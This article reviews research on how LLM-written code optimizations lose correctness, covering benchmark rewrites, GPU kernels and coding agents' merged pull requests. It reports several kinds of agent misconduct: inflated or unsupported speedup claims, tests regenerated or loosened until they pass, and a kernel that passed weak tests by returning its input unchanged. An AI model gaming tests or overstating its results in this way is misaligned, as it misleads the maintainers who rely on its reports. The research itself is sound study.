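After removing rewrites that timed out or did not compile, Dristi and Dwyer analyzed the remaining 3,538. The table shows the percentage that were non-equivalent, with optimization first and simplification second in each pair of figures.

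| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 / 9 | 27 / 16 | 29 / 20 | 19 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 14 / 19 | 9 / 13 | 28 / 44 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 18 / 13 | 18 / 27 | 28 / 30 | 22 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 31 / 33 | 23 / 24 | 16 / 27 | 26 |
| StarChat2 15B | 32 / 26 | 32 / 33 | 35 / 46 | 34 |
| Codestral 22B | 27 / 24 | 51 / 36 | 42 / 40 | 35 |

Even the best model changed the behavior of nearly one program in five, though it was allowed to leave the code unchanged. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so all are old by late 2026 standards. The paper's links for CodeLlama and Olmo-3 also point to base models, which may follow prompt instructions less reliably than instruction-tuned ones.

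Dristi and Dwyer did not measure speed or report how many rewrites were copies of the original. Copies count as equivalent, so if there were any, the rate of non-equivalence among the programs a model changed must be higher than the overall rate.

*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns against presenting results for the remaining 3,538 rewrites as though they covered every attempt, including the 830 that were excluded. Code that does not compile is certainly broken, but a timeout may only mean that the program was too slow to run on so many inputs. If all 830 were broken, the overall loss would be 40% instead of 26%.

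### What the existing tests missed

Each of the three datasets comes with its own tests. Dristi and Dwyer found that 202 of the 933 non-equivalent rewrites, or about 22%, passed them.

For someone who relies on tests, the more useful figure is the share of passing rewrites that are still wrong. The paper doesn't give this figure, but we can estimate it by assuming that every equivalent rewrite passes the tests. There were 3,538 − 933 = 2,605 equivalent rewrites. Adding the 202 gives 2,807 that passed, so the share still wrong is

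202 / 2,807 ≈ 7.2%

or about one in 14. The last column of the table makes the same calculation for each dataset.

| Dataset | Tests per program | Rewrites analyzed | Non-equivalent | Non-equivalent but passed | Share of passing rewrites still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 | 5.6% |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 | 6.8% |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 | 9.6% |
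| Total | – | 3,538 | 933 | 202 | 7.2% |

The true share is slightly higher than 7% if some equivalent rewrites failed the tests, because fewer rewrites would then have passed. It is also higher if fuzzing missed some differences. The paper doesn't separate optimized programs from simplified ones in these counts, so the 7% covers both.

The published numbers also contain an error. The paper lists 1,265 rewrites, but 100 APPS programs, six models and two requests could produce at most 1,200. The dataset figures are therefore approximate.

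APPS has the most tests per program, yet its tests missed about the same share of non-equivalent rewrites as the others' tests did. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of its tests may exercise the same parts of the code. APPS programs are also more complex, so a rewrite can go wrong in more ways.

The 2025 paper compared 465 pairs of original and optimized programs, some optimized by GPT-4 and others by people whose solutions are in PIE. On average, 98.5% of the outputs matched. This average doesn't show how many pairs differed, but a program wrong on 1.5% of inputs would still pass all of ten randomly chosen tests about 86% of the time.

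### Optimization compared with simplification

Dristi and Dwyer found that about 26% of rewrites were not equivalent to the original code, whether the request was to optimize or simplify it. They had expected simplification to be safer because it usually involves smaller edits. The result suggests that much of the risk comes from rewriting code, whatever the goal.

The averages are equal partly because some models have opposite tendencies. On all three datasets, GPT-4o and Codestral broke more programs when optimizing than when simplifying, while CodeLlama and Olmo-3 did the reverse. StarChat2 and Qwen2.5-Coder had mixed results.

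GPT-4o had the lowest overall correctness loss, and its results are the clearest sign that asking for speed adds risk. Averaged equally over the three datasets, it broke 25% of programs when optimizing and 15% when simplifying. Optimization may require harder changes, or GPT-4o may have returned more programs unchanged when asked to simplify. Counting the unchanged programs would help distinguish between these explanations.

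### GPU kernels that had already passed

Researchers have also re-tested GPU kernels that passed KernelBench's correctness check. That check typically compares a kernel with the original code in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, on only five random inputs of one fixed size.

Checks on random inputs can miss errors in some calculations. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example relu(x − 2), which subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with 0. If every random input lies between 0 and 1, the right answer is always 0, and a kernel that ignored its input and returned 0 would pass. The researchers used the model o3-mini to look for flaws in a sample of kernels and write extra tests, which people then checked. When the researchers ran these tests on a large collection of AI-written kernels, they found that the original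 check had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%.

Testing at only one input size can also miss errors. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted typical model mistakes in nine kernels, all of which still passed a check at one fixed size. Testing with varied sizes and number formats exposed all nine and wrongly rejected none of 15 correct kernels. One faulty kernel passed at all ten regular sizes but failed at six of ten deliberately awkward ones, such as a row of three numbers. Because Sarkar planted the mistakes, the experiment doesn't show how often models make them.

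*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) looked for errors in 6,988 kernel programs from the AI CUDA Engineer dataset that had all passed a comparison on random inputs. Its tool, DIRIGO, picks one number in the output and works backward to build a formula for it from each version of the program. A solver then searches for an input that makes the two formulas differ. This covers every possible input for that one number, whereas fuzzing checks the whole output for only some inputs.

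One kernel was supposed to add 64 numbers but added only half. The next operation turns any strongly negative number into almost 0. With the benchmark's usual random inputs, both the full sum and the half sum were strongly negative, so the final results were nearly identical. In a simulation of 400,000 output values, the largest difference was 0.0005, far below the tolerance of 0.01. Testing more random inputs of the same kind would almost certainly not have exposed the fault, but testing inputs with larger positive values would.

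DIRIGO found bugs in 600 of the programs, or 8.6%. It could not finish checking another 3,047 because they took too long or used unsupported features. Among the programs it could check, it found bugs in 15%. For 226 of the 600, it found a specific input that gave a wrong result. The other 374 may give the right answer on most runs, but they broke rules of GPU programming, for instance by letting one thread read memory before another had finished writing it.

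Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, report a much higher failure rate. They tested 2,638 machine-generated kernels already accepted into a public collection. Their checks covered other input sizes and number formats, repeated runs, and special values such as infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). Of these kernels, 62.1% failed at least one check, and 39.5% had failures that would remain at any numerical tolerance.

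Most of the kernels in that 39.5% had replaced a NaN or infinity with an ordinary number. Without the check for these replacements, the figure falls to 8.7%. Whether these kernels are wrong depends on which inputs are allowed. A user whose data never contains such values would not notice the difference. Shah and Shrestha argue that a replacement for a PyTorch operation should treat special values as PyTorch does, because hiding a NaN can hide an error elsewhere.

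Even perfectly chosen inputs would not expose every bug. Vu and Tan (2026), in *Racer*, checked 2,408 kernels from production software, not specifically written by AI, and found 82 bugs. They estimate that an ideal tester comparing outputs could have found only 47 of them. Some of the others wrote to memory outside the output, which such a test would not check. In six cases, the error was smaller than the tolerance a test must allow for correct kernels to pass.

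Newer models still produce kernels that pass only because the tests are weak. *KernelBench-Verified* describes a GPT-5.5 kernel for an operation that replaces negative numbers with 0. The standard inputs were all positive, so the kernel passed by returning them unchanged, with a reported speedup of 374×. It failed when the inputs included negative numbers.

Results on a related task are more encouraging. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026), agents added new optimizations to the LLVM compiler, and the researchers tested these optimizations on automatically altered versions of existing test programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's patches gave valid results in 98.5% of cases, compared with 98.4% for patches written by people and 97.7% for Gemini 3 Flash's. The agents wrote narrow rules for a compiler to apply, which is more constrained than rewriting a whole program.

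## Speedups that coding agents submit to open-source projects

When a coding agent sends a pull request to a real project, the project's maintainers decide whether the patch is correct, as researchers do on a benchmark, but they rarely have an expert's solution to compare it with. If they accept the patch, they merge it into the project's code.

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the code for 30 performance fixes that agents had written and maintainers had merged. By their criterion, 18 of the fixes improved performance. Another three made the code faster, but by less than the agent had claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or made it slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behavior on inputs that the fixes' own tests didn't cover.

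### From 71,677 pull requests to 1,262 performance fixes

Qi and colleagues started from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. The version they used has 71,677 pull requests, dating up to October 2025, from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity). Most are unrelated to speed, so the researchers filtered them in three steps.

A text filter first selected 7,660 pull requests containing phrases typical of performance problems and their solutions. Two language models then classified each one, and a third settled disagreements. This left 1,613 whose main purpose was to stop the product wasting time, memory or other resources. Two of the researchers independently read all 1,613, and a third decided the cases where they disagreed. They confirmed 1,262 performance fixes in 582 repositories. Most of the pull requests they dropped were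 new features or reorganized code whose descriptions mentioned performance. The researchers estimate that the text filter missed about a tenth of the real fixes.

Six agents wrote the fixes: GitHub Copilot (488), OpenAI Codex (438), Devin (147), Cursor (112), Claude Code (60) and Google Jules (17). All the fixes date from 2025 or earlier, so the models behind them are older than those in use in late 2026. When the dataset ended, 157 fixes were awaiting a decision. Maintainers had merged 625 of the other 1,105 (57%).

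### Thirty merged fixes run again

Qi and colleagues chose the 30 fixes from 216 merged ones that had changed at least one test file. They needed code they could run repeatedly in isolation, so they left out fixes that depended on a network, database, graphics processor or user interface. They also left out projects their tools could not build. The sample has 11 fixes in Java, seven in Python, six in TypeScript, four in Go and two in Rust.

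They timed the code before and after each fix on three input sizes, running each version 12 times per size. A fix met their criterion if it made the code at least 5% faster on the largest input and the difference was statistically clear. If the agent had claimed a specific speedup, the measured speedup also had to be consistent with that claim.

| Result on the largest input | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Met the criterion | 18 |
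| Faster, but by less than the agent claimed | 3 |
| No gain of at least 5% | 6 |
| Slower | 3 |

Ten of the agents' descriptions claimed a specific gain, and the measurements matched the claim in four cases. The result often depended on input size, and eight of the 30 fixes made the code slower on at least one of the three sizes.

To look for changes in behavior, the researchers then generated tests aimed at every line a fix had changed, repaired the tests until they compiled, and ran them on the old and new versions, much as in differential fuzzing.

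The two versions gave different outputs in 24 of the 30 fixes. In ten of these, the difference was intended or did not matter to the code's users. One parser, for example, now reported an error on an input that had made the old version hang. The other 14 fixes changed the code's behavior in ways their descriptions did not mention.

Ten of those 14 were more serious because the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. These ten, a third of the sample, are correctness losses in the strict sense. The count depends on the researchers' judgment of what each function was for.

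### A missing key and a wrong permission

One of the ten is in java-util, a library of tools for Java programs. Its compact map stores values under keys, and the old code found a key by checking each one in turn. The agent replaced this with a binary search, which looks at the middle key, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats. The new version was 4.8 times as fast on a map of 600 keys, but 9% slower on the four keys in the agent's own test.

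A binary search works only if the keys are in the order it expects. The new version could fail to find a key that was in the map if a program had inserted the keys in descending order. The project later fixed the bug.

Another example is in rbac, a library that decides what each user may do. It assigns permissions to roles, which can inherit more from a parent role. Suppose editors inherit permission to open a document from readers, and also have their own version of that permission, which applies only under a certain condition. After the agent's change, if that condition failed, the library could refuse access that the old code allowed through the inherited permission. The change also made wildcard searches start matching inherited operations. Errors in a permission check can lock out legitimate users or let in the wrong ones, without necessarily causing a crash that would alert a maintainer.

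Some of the other faults appear only past a certain size. A rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client through when more than 1,024 clients were active. A store of game-like entities and their components crashed when a program registered its 32nd type of component.

In the numerical library numbagg, an agent switched the calculation of covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together, to a formula that needs only one pass through the data. The usual one-pass formula is

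covariance = mean of (x × y) − (mean of x) × (mean of y)

This is algebraically correct, but when the values are large and vary little, the two terms are huge and almost equal, so subtracting one from the other leaves mostly rounding error. On data far from zero, the new code's relative error reached 13%.

The sample of 30 fixes is small. Even if it were random, 14 out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 64%. It was not random, and fixes that come with tests and run easily in isolation may be safer or riskier than others. The experiment shows that maintainers do merge such faults, but not how common they are among all performance fixes by agents.

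### Tests that come with the fixes

Agents changed at least one test file in 37% of their performance fixes, and these changes varied widely. Qi and colleagues grouped the fixes by type of test change and compared how often maintainers merged each group.

| Test change | Share of fixes | Merged, of those closed |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or changes a performance test or benchmark | 11% | 51% |
| Changes only tests of what the code does | 16% | 54% |
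| Only adapts existing tests to the new code | 10% | 60% |
| None | 63% | 58% |

The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. Overall, maintainers merged 55% of the fixes with test changes and 58% of those without.

Adapting a test can mean replacing its expected output with whatever the new code produces. Codex often did this in Mochi, a compiler, by regenerating files of expected output. This is sometimes legitimate, because some optimizations are supposed to change the compiler's output. But a test adapted this way can't reveal an unwanted change unless somebody reads the new expected output.

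Performance tests can be just as uninformative. Copilot added a test requiring a function in the build tool Rsbuild to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code took about 0.041 milliseconds, so the test would pass even if the function became 2,000 times slower.

In the 30 merged fixes that Qi and colleagues re-ran, the tests executed a median of 89% of the changed lines, but no test included the inputs that exposed the faults described above. For four fixes, including the one in java-util, the merged code failed the fix's own tests.

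In 28 cases, the fix's tests could run on the old code, and in 17 of those they passed. Correctness tests normally pass on both versions, but they don't measure whether the code became faster. Only two of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code because it was too slow.

### Why a merge is weak evidence of correctness

Many merges happen too quickly for a thorough check. Half of the merged fixes in the full set of 1,262 were merged within about 1.2 hours of opening. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the person who runs them, and that person usually merges the result. Qi and colleagues counted 306 such merges. Of these, 209 happened within an hour, and 97% of those 209 have no written comment from anyone.

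Codex changed wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio, to save the data behind its frequency display so that zooming would not require recalculating it. The code checked whether the saved data belonged to the current audio, but never recorded which audio the data came from. The library therefore still repeated the calculation every time it drew decoded audio.

People can test a patch on their own computers, so a short or missing discussion doesn't prove that nobody looked at the code. Still, written reviews by people are uncommon for agents' pull requests in general. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 of these pull requests and found no recorded review for 61%, reviews only by other agents for 23%, and some human participation for 16%.

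Maintainers' habits also affect the outcome. Qi and colleagues found that projects that had previously merged at most 40% of their agents' pull requests merged 33% of the performance fixes, compared with 84% for projects that had merged more than 90%. In crewAI, a framework for building agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that, by its account, duplicated text in a prompt. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines, got another contributor's approval and merged the change within 14 minutes.

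The code itself has some effect on whether a fix is merged. Qi and colleagues showed a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project. Without seeing the outcomes, the model picked the merged fix in 33 pairs. It mostly cited readability, modest claims and the absence of unnecessary additions. A maintainer who judges by the same qualities will favor tidy patches, but a tidy patch can still be incorrect, for example if its binary search misses a key.

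Opu, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?*, found that maintainers rejected 36.5% of agents' performance pull requests, compared with 22.7% of the agents' other pull requests. Maintainers may be more careful with optimizations, but rejections are hard to interpret. In Qi and colleagues' data, maintainers gave no reason for 61% of rejections and cited incorrect behavior or a regression for only 8%.

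Qi and colleagues also re-ran 23 rejected fixes whose descriptions included a measurement. The claimed gain held up in six cases, partly held up in four and failed in 13. Two of the ten fixes that ran faster broke something. With one of them, the browser automation tool browser-use found only 1,334 of the 2,000 clickable items on a test page. The researchers selected and measured the rejected fixes differently from the merged ones, so these results don't show that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad ones.

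*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used a code analyzer to check 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects and similarly found that a merge did not reliably indicate good code. The analyzer looks for suspicious or poorly structured code but does not compare the program's behavior before and after the change.

### Reasoning and measurement in pull requests

The evidence in a pull request might be more informative than the merge itself. In *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?*, first published in December 2025, Peng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared 280 performance pull requests by agents with 77 by people, after excluding those with no meaningful performance change.

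Agents gave evidence that the change improved performance in 45.7% of their pull requests, and people did in 63.6%. The evidence could be a benchmark, a profile of where the program spends its time, an argument from the code, or an informal report of a local test. Agents' evidence was usually an argument, for example that a new algorithm needs fewer steps. People relied on benchmarks more often.

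This kind of argument can be correct about speed without accounting for a change in behavior. For example, the binary search in java-util does need fewer steps than checking every key. Reported measurements can also be unreliable, as in a pull request where an agent claimed a 7,400× speedup but supplied no benchmark code.

The first study had few human pull requests, and they came only from projects with at least 500 stars, while the agents' came from projects with at least 100. In October 2026, the group published a larger study, *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), which applied the same star threshold to both. It covers 1,130 pull requests by agents and 1,130 by people, matched by week, from December 2024 to June 2026.

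| | Agents, first study | People, first study | Agents, larger study | People, larger study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 57% | 65% | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Reported validation | 45.7% | 63.6% | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Of those, relied mainly on reasoning | 67.2% | 44.9% | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Of those, relied mainly on benchmarks | 25% | 49% | 46.1% | 57.2% |

In the larger study, agents reported validation about as often as people did, and their use of benchmarks grew quickly. In the second quarter of 2025, benchmarks were the main evidence in 31.6% of agents' validated pull requests, compared with 49.4% of people's. A year later, the shares were 60.1% for agents and 58.7% for people.

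Part of the difference between the studies comes from their methods. The larger study found validation in 69.5% of agents' pull requests from the first half of its period, compared with 45.7% in the first study, which covers similar dates. The researchers had changed their labeling method, and fewer than half of the first study's agent pull requests appear in the larger one. The growing use of benchmarks is better evidence of a real change, because it comes from one study with one method.

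More reported benchmarks do not necessarily mean better testing. Peng and colleagues did not run any of the code, and they note that agents may have learned to imitate how people report benchmarks. About half of the validated pull requests in both groups gave no performance figure that the researchers could extract. Both studies examined evidence of speed, so neither shows how often the optimized code still behaved correctly. The "human" group may include some AI-assisted work, since the researchers could exclude only pull requests with visible signs of it.

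### Faults that people repair later

Qi and colleagues did not re-run any fixes written by people, so we don't know how many human fixes would fail the same check. The nearest comparisons are counts of how often somebody had to repair a change after it was merged.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) compared how often agents' and people's pull requests of all kinds needed repair after they were merged. Within 30 days, a later pull request repaired 3.68% of the agents' merged changes and 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents' changes therefore seem to need repair somewhat more often, but these figures leave out repairs made after 30 days and faults that nobody noticed.

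An older study, *Discovering, Reporting, and Fixing Performance Bugs* (Nistor, Jiang and Tan, 2013), examined human fixes for 210 performance bugs in Mozilla and two parts of the Eclipse programming environment. It followed the fixes for several years and found that they introduced new functional bugs in 3.4% to 16.7% of cases, depending on the project, or about 10% overall. Fixes for other kinds of bugs did so in 3.4% to 8.2% of cases, and the difference was statistically significant only in Mozilla.

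That 10% is much lower than the 14 in 30 that Qi and colleagues found, but it includes only faults that somebody discovered and repaired. Generated tests can find faults that no user has encountered yet, and a fault that users do encounter may take a long time to trace. One Mozilla patch changed 36 lines to improve performance and got one text pattern wrong, which made the Firebird browser build incorrect web addresses. The bug report came a year later.

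## What the broken optimizations get wrong

A faster program often works only under a condition the original didn't need. For example, the formula n(n+1)/2 for summing the numbers from 1 to n needs the product n(n+1) to fit in 32 bits. If the model doesn't check the condition, the new program may run normally but give wrong answers on some inputs.

About half of the failures classified by Ye et al. and by Cui et al. were programs that ran but produced wrong results. Most of the cases below come from models released between 2023 and 2025. The cases illustrate the kinds of mistakes models make and can't be used to estimate how often current models make them.

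### Assumptions about the input

Waghjale and colleagues use the term "spurious optimization" for a change that makes a program faster but wrong. They illustrate it with a function that finds a number in a list. The slow version checks the items from left to right and returns the position of the first match, while the fast version uses binary search. They wrote this example themselves, but the agent that changed java-util made the same kind of mistake in a real project.

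| List | Number to find | Linear search | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | position 2 | position 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | position 1 | position 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | position 0 | not found |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | position 0 | position 1 |

In the third row, binary search checks the middle item, which is 1. Because 1 is less than 3, it discards everything to the left, including the 3 it is searching for. It then checks the 2 and stops without finding the 3.

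According to one of the paper's captions, the list is sorted, which rules out the third row but not the fourth. A sorted list can contain duplicates, and binary search may return any of the matching positions. The two versions are therefore interchangeable only if the list is sorted and either it has no duplicates or the caller only wants to know whether the number is there. Sorting the list first wouldn't help with a single search, because sorting takes longer than checking every item and also changes the positions.

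A small test suite could miss the fault even if it includes unsorted lists. There are six ways to arrange the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and three numbers to look for, which makes 18 possible searches. Binary search gives the right answer in 12 of them. Five searches picked at random would all pass about 13% of the time.

Singhal and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 rewrote a Python program that reads a list of whole numbers. If every number is odd, as in 3, 5, 7, the original prints 0 and GPT-4's version prints some other number. The problem's tests caught this error, but random inputs might have missed it. If each number is equally likely to be odd or even, a list of ten numbers has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being all odd, so a set of 1,000 random lists would include no such list about 38% of the time.

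### The order of computation

Srad is a short C program that reduces speckle, a grainy noise, in images. Its first pass calculates how much each pixel differs from its four neighbors, and its second pass uses those differences to update the image. Every difference must be calculated from the old image.

In the experiment by Cui and colleagues, o1 merged the two passes into one loop, which used the image to calculate differences while also changing it. By the time the loop reached a pixel, it had already updated some of that pixel's neighbors but not others, so the calculation mixed old and new values. Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.5 failed for similar reasons.

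A simplified version with one row of pixels shows the effect. Each pixel changes by a quarter of its difference from each neighbor:

new value = old value + ¼ × [(left − old value) + (right − old value)]

A pixel at the end of the row has only one neighbor, so the term for the missing one is 0.

| Row before | Two passes | One merged loop |
|---|---|---|
| 64, 0, 0 | 48, 16, 0 | 48, 12, 3 |
| 0, 0, 64 | 0, 16, 48 | 0, 16, 52 |
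| 100, 101, 102 | 100.25, 101, 101.75 | 100.25, 101.06, 101.77 |
| 64, 64, 64 | 64, 64, 64 | 64, 64, 64 |

In the first row, the middle pixel should gain a quarter of 64, which is 16. The merged loop has already reduced the left pixel to 48, so the middle one gains only 12. The last pixel should stay at 0, but it gains a quarter of that 12, which is 3.

The first two rows are mirror images, and so are their correct results. But the merged loop gives results that depend on which end it starts from. A test on a single-color image would not reveal this, and a test on a smooth image might not either, because the errors in the third row are small enough to pass the usual numerical check with both tolerances at 0.001.

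Writing the new values into a second array fixes this simplified version, because the old values stay intact until the loop ends. Before merging loops, a compiler checks whether a later step still needs a value that an earlier step would overwrite.

Changing the order of a calculation is sometimes valid. Some methods for solving equations, such as Gauss–Seidel, use each new value as soon as it is available. In the same experiment, o1 reordered the steps of a program that predicts how RNA folds so that several threads could fill in its table at once, and the many-core version ran about seven times faster.

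### Shortcuts that fit one workload

In SWE-fficiency, an agent has to speed up a library for one slow script. Ma and colleagues found patches that relied on details of that script, such as the shape or type of its data. At worst, these patches gave wrong results for other uses of the library.

The pandas method groupby.apply splits a table into groups, runs the caller's function on each group and combines the results. One patch made it return the original table unchanged. Suppose a table lists scores of 1 and 3 for team A and 10 for team B, and the caller's function subtracts each team's average. The original method returns −1, 1 and 0, while the patched one returns 1, 3 and 10. The patch is correct only if the caller's function leaves every group unchanged.

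The timing script may not expose such a fault. The sample scripts that Ma and colleagues publish run an operation many times and print only how long it took, so they would finish normally even if the operation returned a wrong result. The benchmark therefore also needs the library's own tests.

Another patch replaced NumPy's arange function, which creates evenly spaced numbers, while the program was running. Because the program's code shares NumPy, the replacement affected all code that called arange through it, not just the slow script. Even if the new function handled the script's calls correctly, it could break callers that used other options.

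Ma and colleagues also describe shortcuts that skip a comparison when both sides are the same object. This is usually safe, but NaN, the floating-point value for an invalid result, is not equal to itself. If a column contains 1 and NaN, comparing it with itself item by item should give true for 1 and false for NaN, but a shortcut without an exception for NaN gives true for both.

A shortcut that works only for some inputs can be correct if the code checks that it applies. In one pandas task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a faster route for comparisons whose results had no missing values. For the other comparisons, it wrote separate code that records which values are missing. Its patch was 2.3 times as fast as the original. The expert's patch was 20.5 times as fast as the original because it avoided a slow conversion in every case.

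Experts also optimize for particular workloads. NumPy's maintainers accepted a change that sped up operations on small arrays but added overhead for large ones, and pandas' maintainers accepted extra work on short tables to fix a slowdown on long ones. In both cases, other workloads ran somewhat slower but still produced correct results.

### How a cache goes stale

Agents in SWE-fficiency often added caches. A cache saves a result under a key, such as the function's input, and returns that result the next time the same key is used. The saved result goes stale when something that affects it changes but the key stays the same.

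Suppose a column contains 1, 2 and 3, and an optimized library saves the total, 6, the first time a program requests it. If the program then changes the 1 to 10 and requests the total again, the original library recalculates it and returns 15, but the optimized one still returns 6. A test that creates a new column and requests the total once would miss this fault. To catch it, a test has to request the total both before and after changing the data.

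The library could clear the saved total whenever the data changes, but its developers would have to find every place where the data can change. This is hard in NumPy, where two arrays can share memory, so a change to one also changes the other. Making the whole column part of the key would be safer, but the library would have to read every number to check the key, which takes about as long as adding them up.

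A cache can also fail by giving several callers the same object. Suppose a replacement for arange saves the array 0, 1, 2 and returns that same array every time. If one caller changes the first number to 99, the next caller gets 99, 1, 2. The original function creates a new array for each call, so the next caller would still get 0, 1, 2.

### Lost error handling

An optimization can also remove code that deals with errors, such as a check on the input or a step that closes a file. Checks take time, so removing them can make a program faster. When Ma and colleagues had a model sort the experts' patches by type, one category included removing assertions (checks that stop the program if something is wrong) from code that runs often.

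Suppose a function rejects any quantity below 1, then multiplies the quantity by a price. Given a price of 5 and a quantity of −2, it stops with an error. An optimized version without the check gives the same result for every valid order, but here it returns −10, which a shop's software might treat as a refund.

If no caller can ever send a negative quantity, the check is unnecessary and removing it is safe. But programmers usually add such checks because they expect that a caller might send invalid input.

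Lost cleanup code is harder to detect. Suppose a function locks a file so that no other program can change it, processes the records, and then unlocks the file even if an error occurs. A faster version unlocks the file only when everything succeeds. If a record is damaged, both versions stop with the same error message, but the faster one leaves the file locked, and the next program that needs it may wait forever. A test that compares only results and error messages would pass. To find the fault, a tester would have to cause an error on purpose and then check the lock.

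The failure breakdowns by Ye and colleagues and Cui and colleagues have no category for lost error handling, so they can't show how common it is. Contest programs also reveal little about it, because the problem statements guarantee valid input and most solutions have no input checks to lose. Libraries such as pandas have tests for error messages, so SWE-fficiency probably catches some lost checks, but its failure rates don't separate these from other failed tests.

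In the search example from Waghjale and colleagues, the slow version returns −1 if the number isn't in the list. The fast version, as printed, lacks that line, so Python returns None instead. Code that checks for −1 would then treat the failed search as successful. The line may be missing only because the code had to fit in a figure.

### Why models break working code

Ye and colleagues suggest that larger edits carry more risk. Their evidence is a comparison of models trained on PIE's pairs with models trained on problem-oriented pairs, which involve larger rewrites. With eight answers per program, four of the five models trained on the larger rewrites scored one to five points lower than their PIE-trained counterparts on the share of programs with at least one correct answer. With one answer per program, only one of the five did worse.

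The results for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B show how both can happen.

| Training data | One answer correct | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| PIE's pairs | 46.5% | 88.0% |
| Problem-oriented pairs | 61.6% | 83.0% |

After training on the larger rewrites, the model's individual answers were correct more often, but all eight of its answers were wrong for 17% of programs, up from 12% before. This may be because a model that has learned to switch algorithms tends to choose the same one each time, so more attempts don't help much if that choice is wrong for the program.

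Other evidence counts against edit size as the main cause. Models trained on the pairs that differed most in structure were correct more often than those trained on the most similar pairs, although this compares the edits in the training data, not the edits the models made. Dristi and Dwyer found that models broke about as many programs when asked to simplify code, which usually leads to smaller edits, as when asked to optimize it. The change that broke Srad only merged two loops. A direct test would compare the sizes of broken and correct rewrites.

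Models may also lack information about how other code uses the code they change. This could explain the arange patch and the search function, whose code doesn't show whether its lists are sorted. PIE's prompt contains the program but not the problem statement, so the model also has to guess the limits on the input.

Missing information can't explain the error in Srad, because the prompt contained the whole program, including both loops, in fewer than 700 tokens. In SWE-fficiency, the agents had instructions to keep the library functionally equivalent to the original and could search all of it for callers, although they may not have done so. In the Java experiment by Yi and colleagues, adding the benchmark that calls the code had almost no effect on correctness, but a benchmark is only one caller.

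Ma and colleagues propose that models have a "convenience bias", a tendency to make small edits that suit one input instead of the structural changes that experts make. They base this on reading patches and don't report how many of the failed patches were shortcuts of this kind. They measured where models and experts gained speed only for patches that passed the tests. Convenience bias is therefore better supported as an explanation for models' smaller speedups than for their broken code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's shortcut for columns without missing values fits this pattern, but its main drawback was speed.

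Singhal and colleagues suggest that models don't treat correctness as a strict requirement when asked for something else. They also tested whether models can recognize bugs by showing each model 164 pairs of short functions, one correct and one with a planted bug, and asking it to pick the faulty one. A pair counted only if the model was right with the functions in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%.

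GPT-4 scored 95.7%, yet it broke more than 30% of the working programs it was asked to speed up. An inability to recognize bugs therefore probably doesn't fully explain its failures, though a planted bug shown beside the correct version is easier to spot than a mistake in its own new code. DeepSeekCoder 33B scored only 20.7%, even though it could repair 81% of the same faulty functions. A poor understanding of what the code does remains a plausible cause of that model's failures.

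## How much tests and other checks help

Best@k generates k rewrites of a program and keeps the fastest one that passes the tests. When Shypula and colleagues tried this on PIE with their best fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, the share of programs with a correct rewrite rose from 61.55% with one attempt to 95.09% with eight.

### Several answers from the same model

If every answer had its own 61.55% chance of being correct, the chance that all eight were wrong would be

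0.3845^8 ≈ 0.0005

If the model were equally likely to fail on every program, at least one of its answers would be correct for 99.95% of programs, and fewer than one of the 978 test programs would have no correct answer. In fact, 48 had none. The failures cluster on certain programs, which the model gets wrong almost every time it tries.

The Qwen2.5-Coder 32B model that Ye and colleagues trained on problem-oriented pairs also happened to score 61.55% with one answer. They published its results for every number of answers up to eight.

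| Answers per program | Percent correct, measured | If answers were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.55% | 61.55% |
| 2 | 67.95% | 85.22% |
| 4 | 74.90% | 97.81% |
| 8 | 83.03% | 99.95% |

The second answer was correct for only 17% of the programs that the first had broken. If the two answers had failed independently, it would have been correct for 62%. Each further answer takes as much compute as the first but adds less.

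GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 started at the same point and ended 12 points apart, perhaps because GPT-3.5's answers varied more. Shypula and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's answers lacked variety. With step-by-step reasoning, generating eight answers instead of one raised correctness from 63.09% to 84.87% for GPT-4 and from 65.95% to 91.72% for GPT-3.5.

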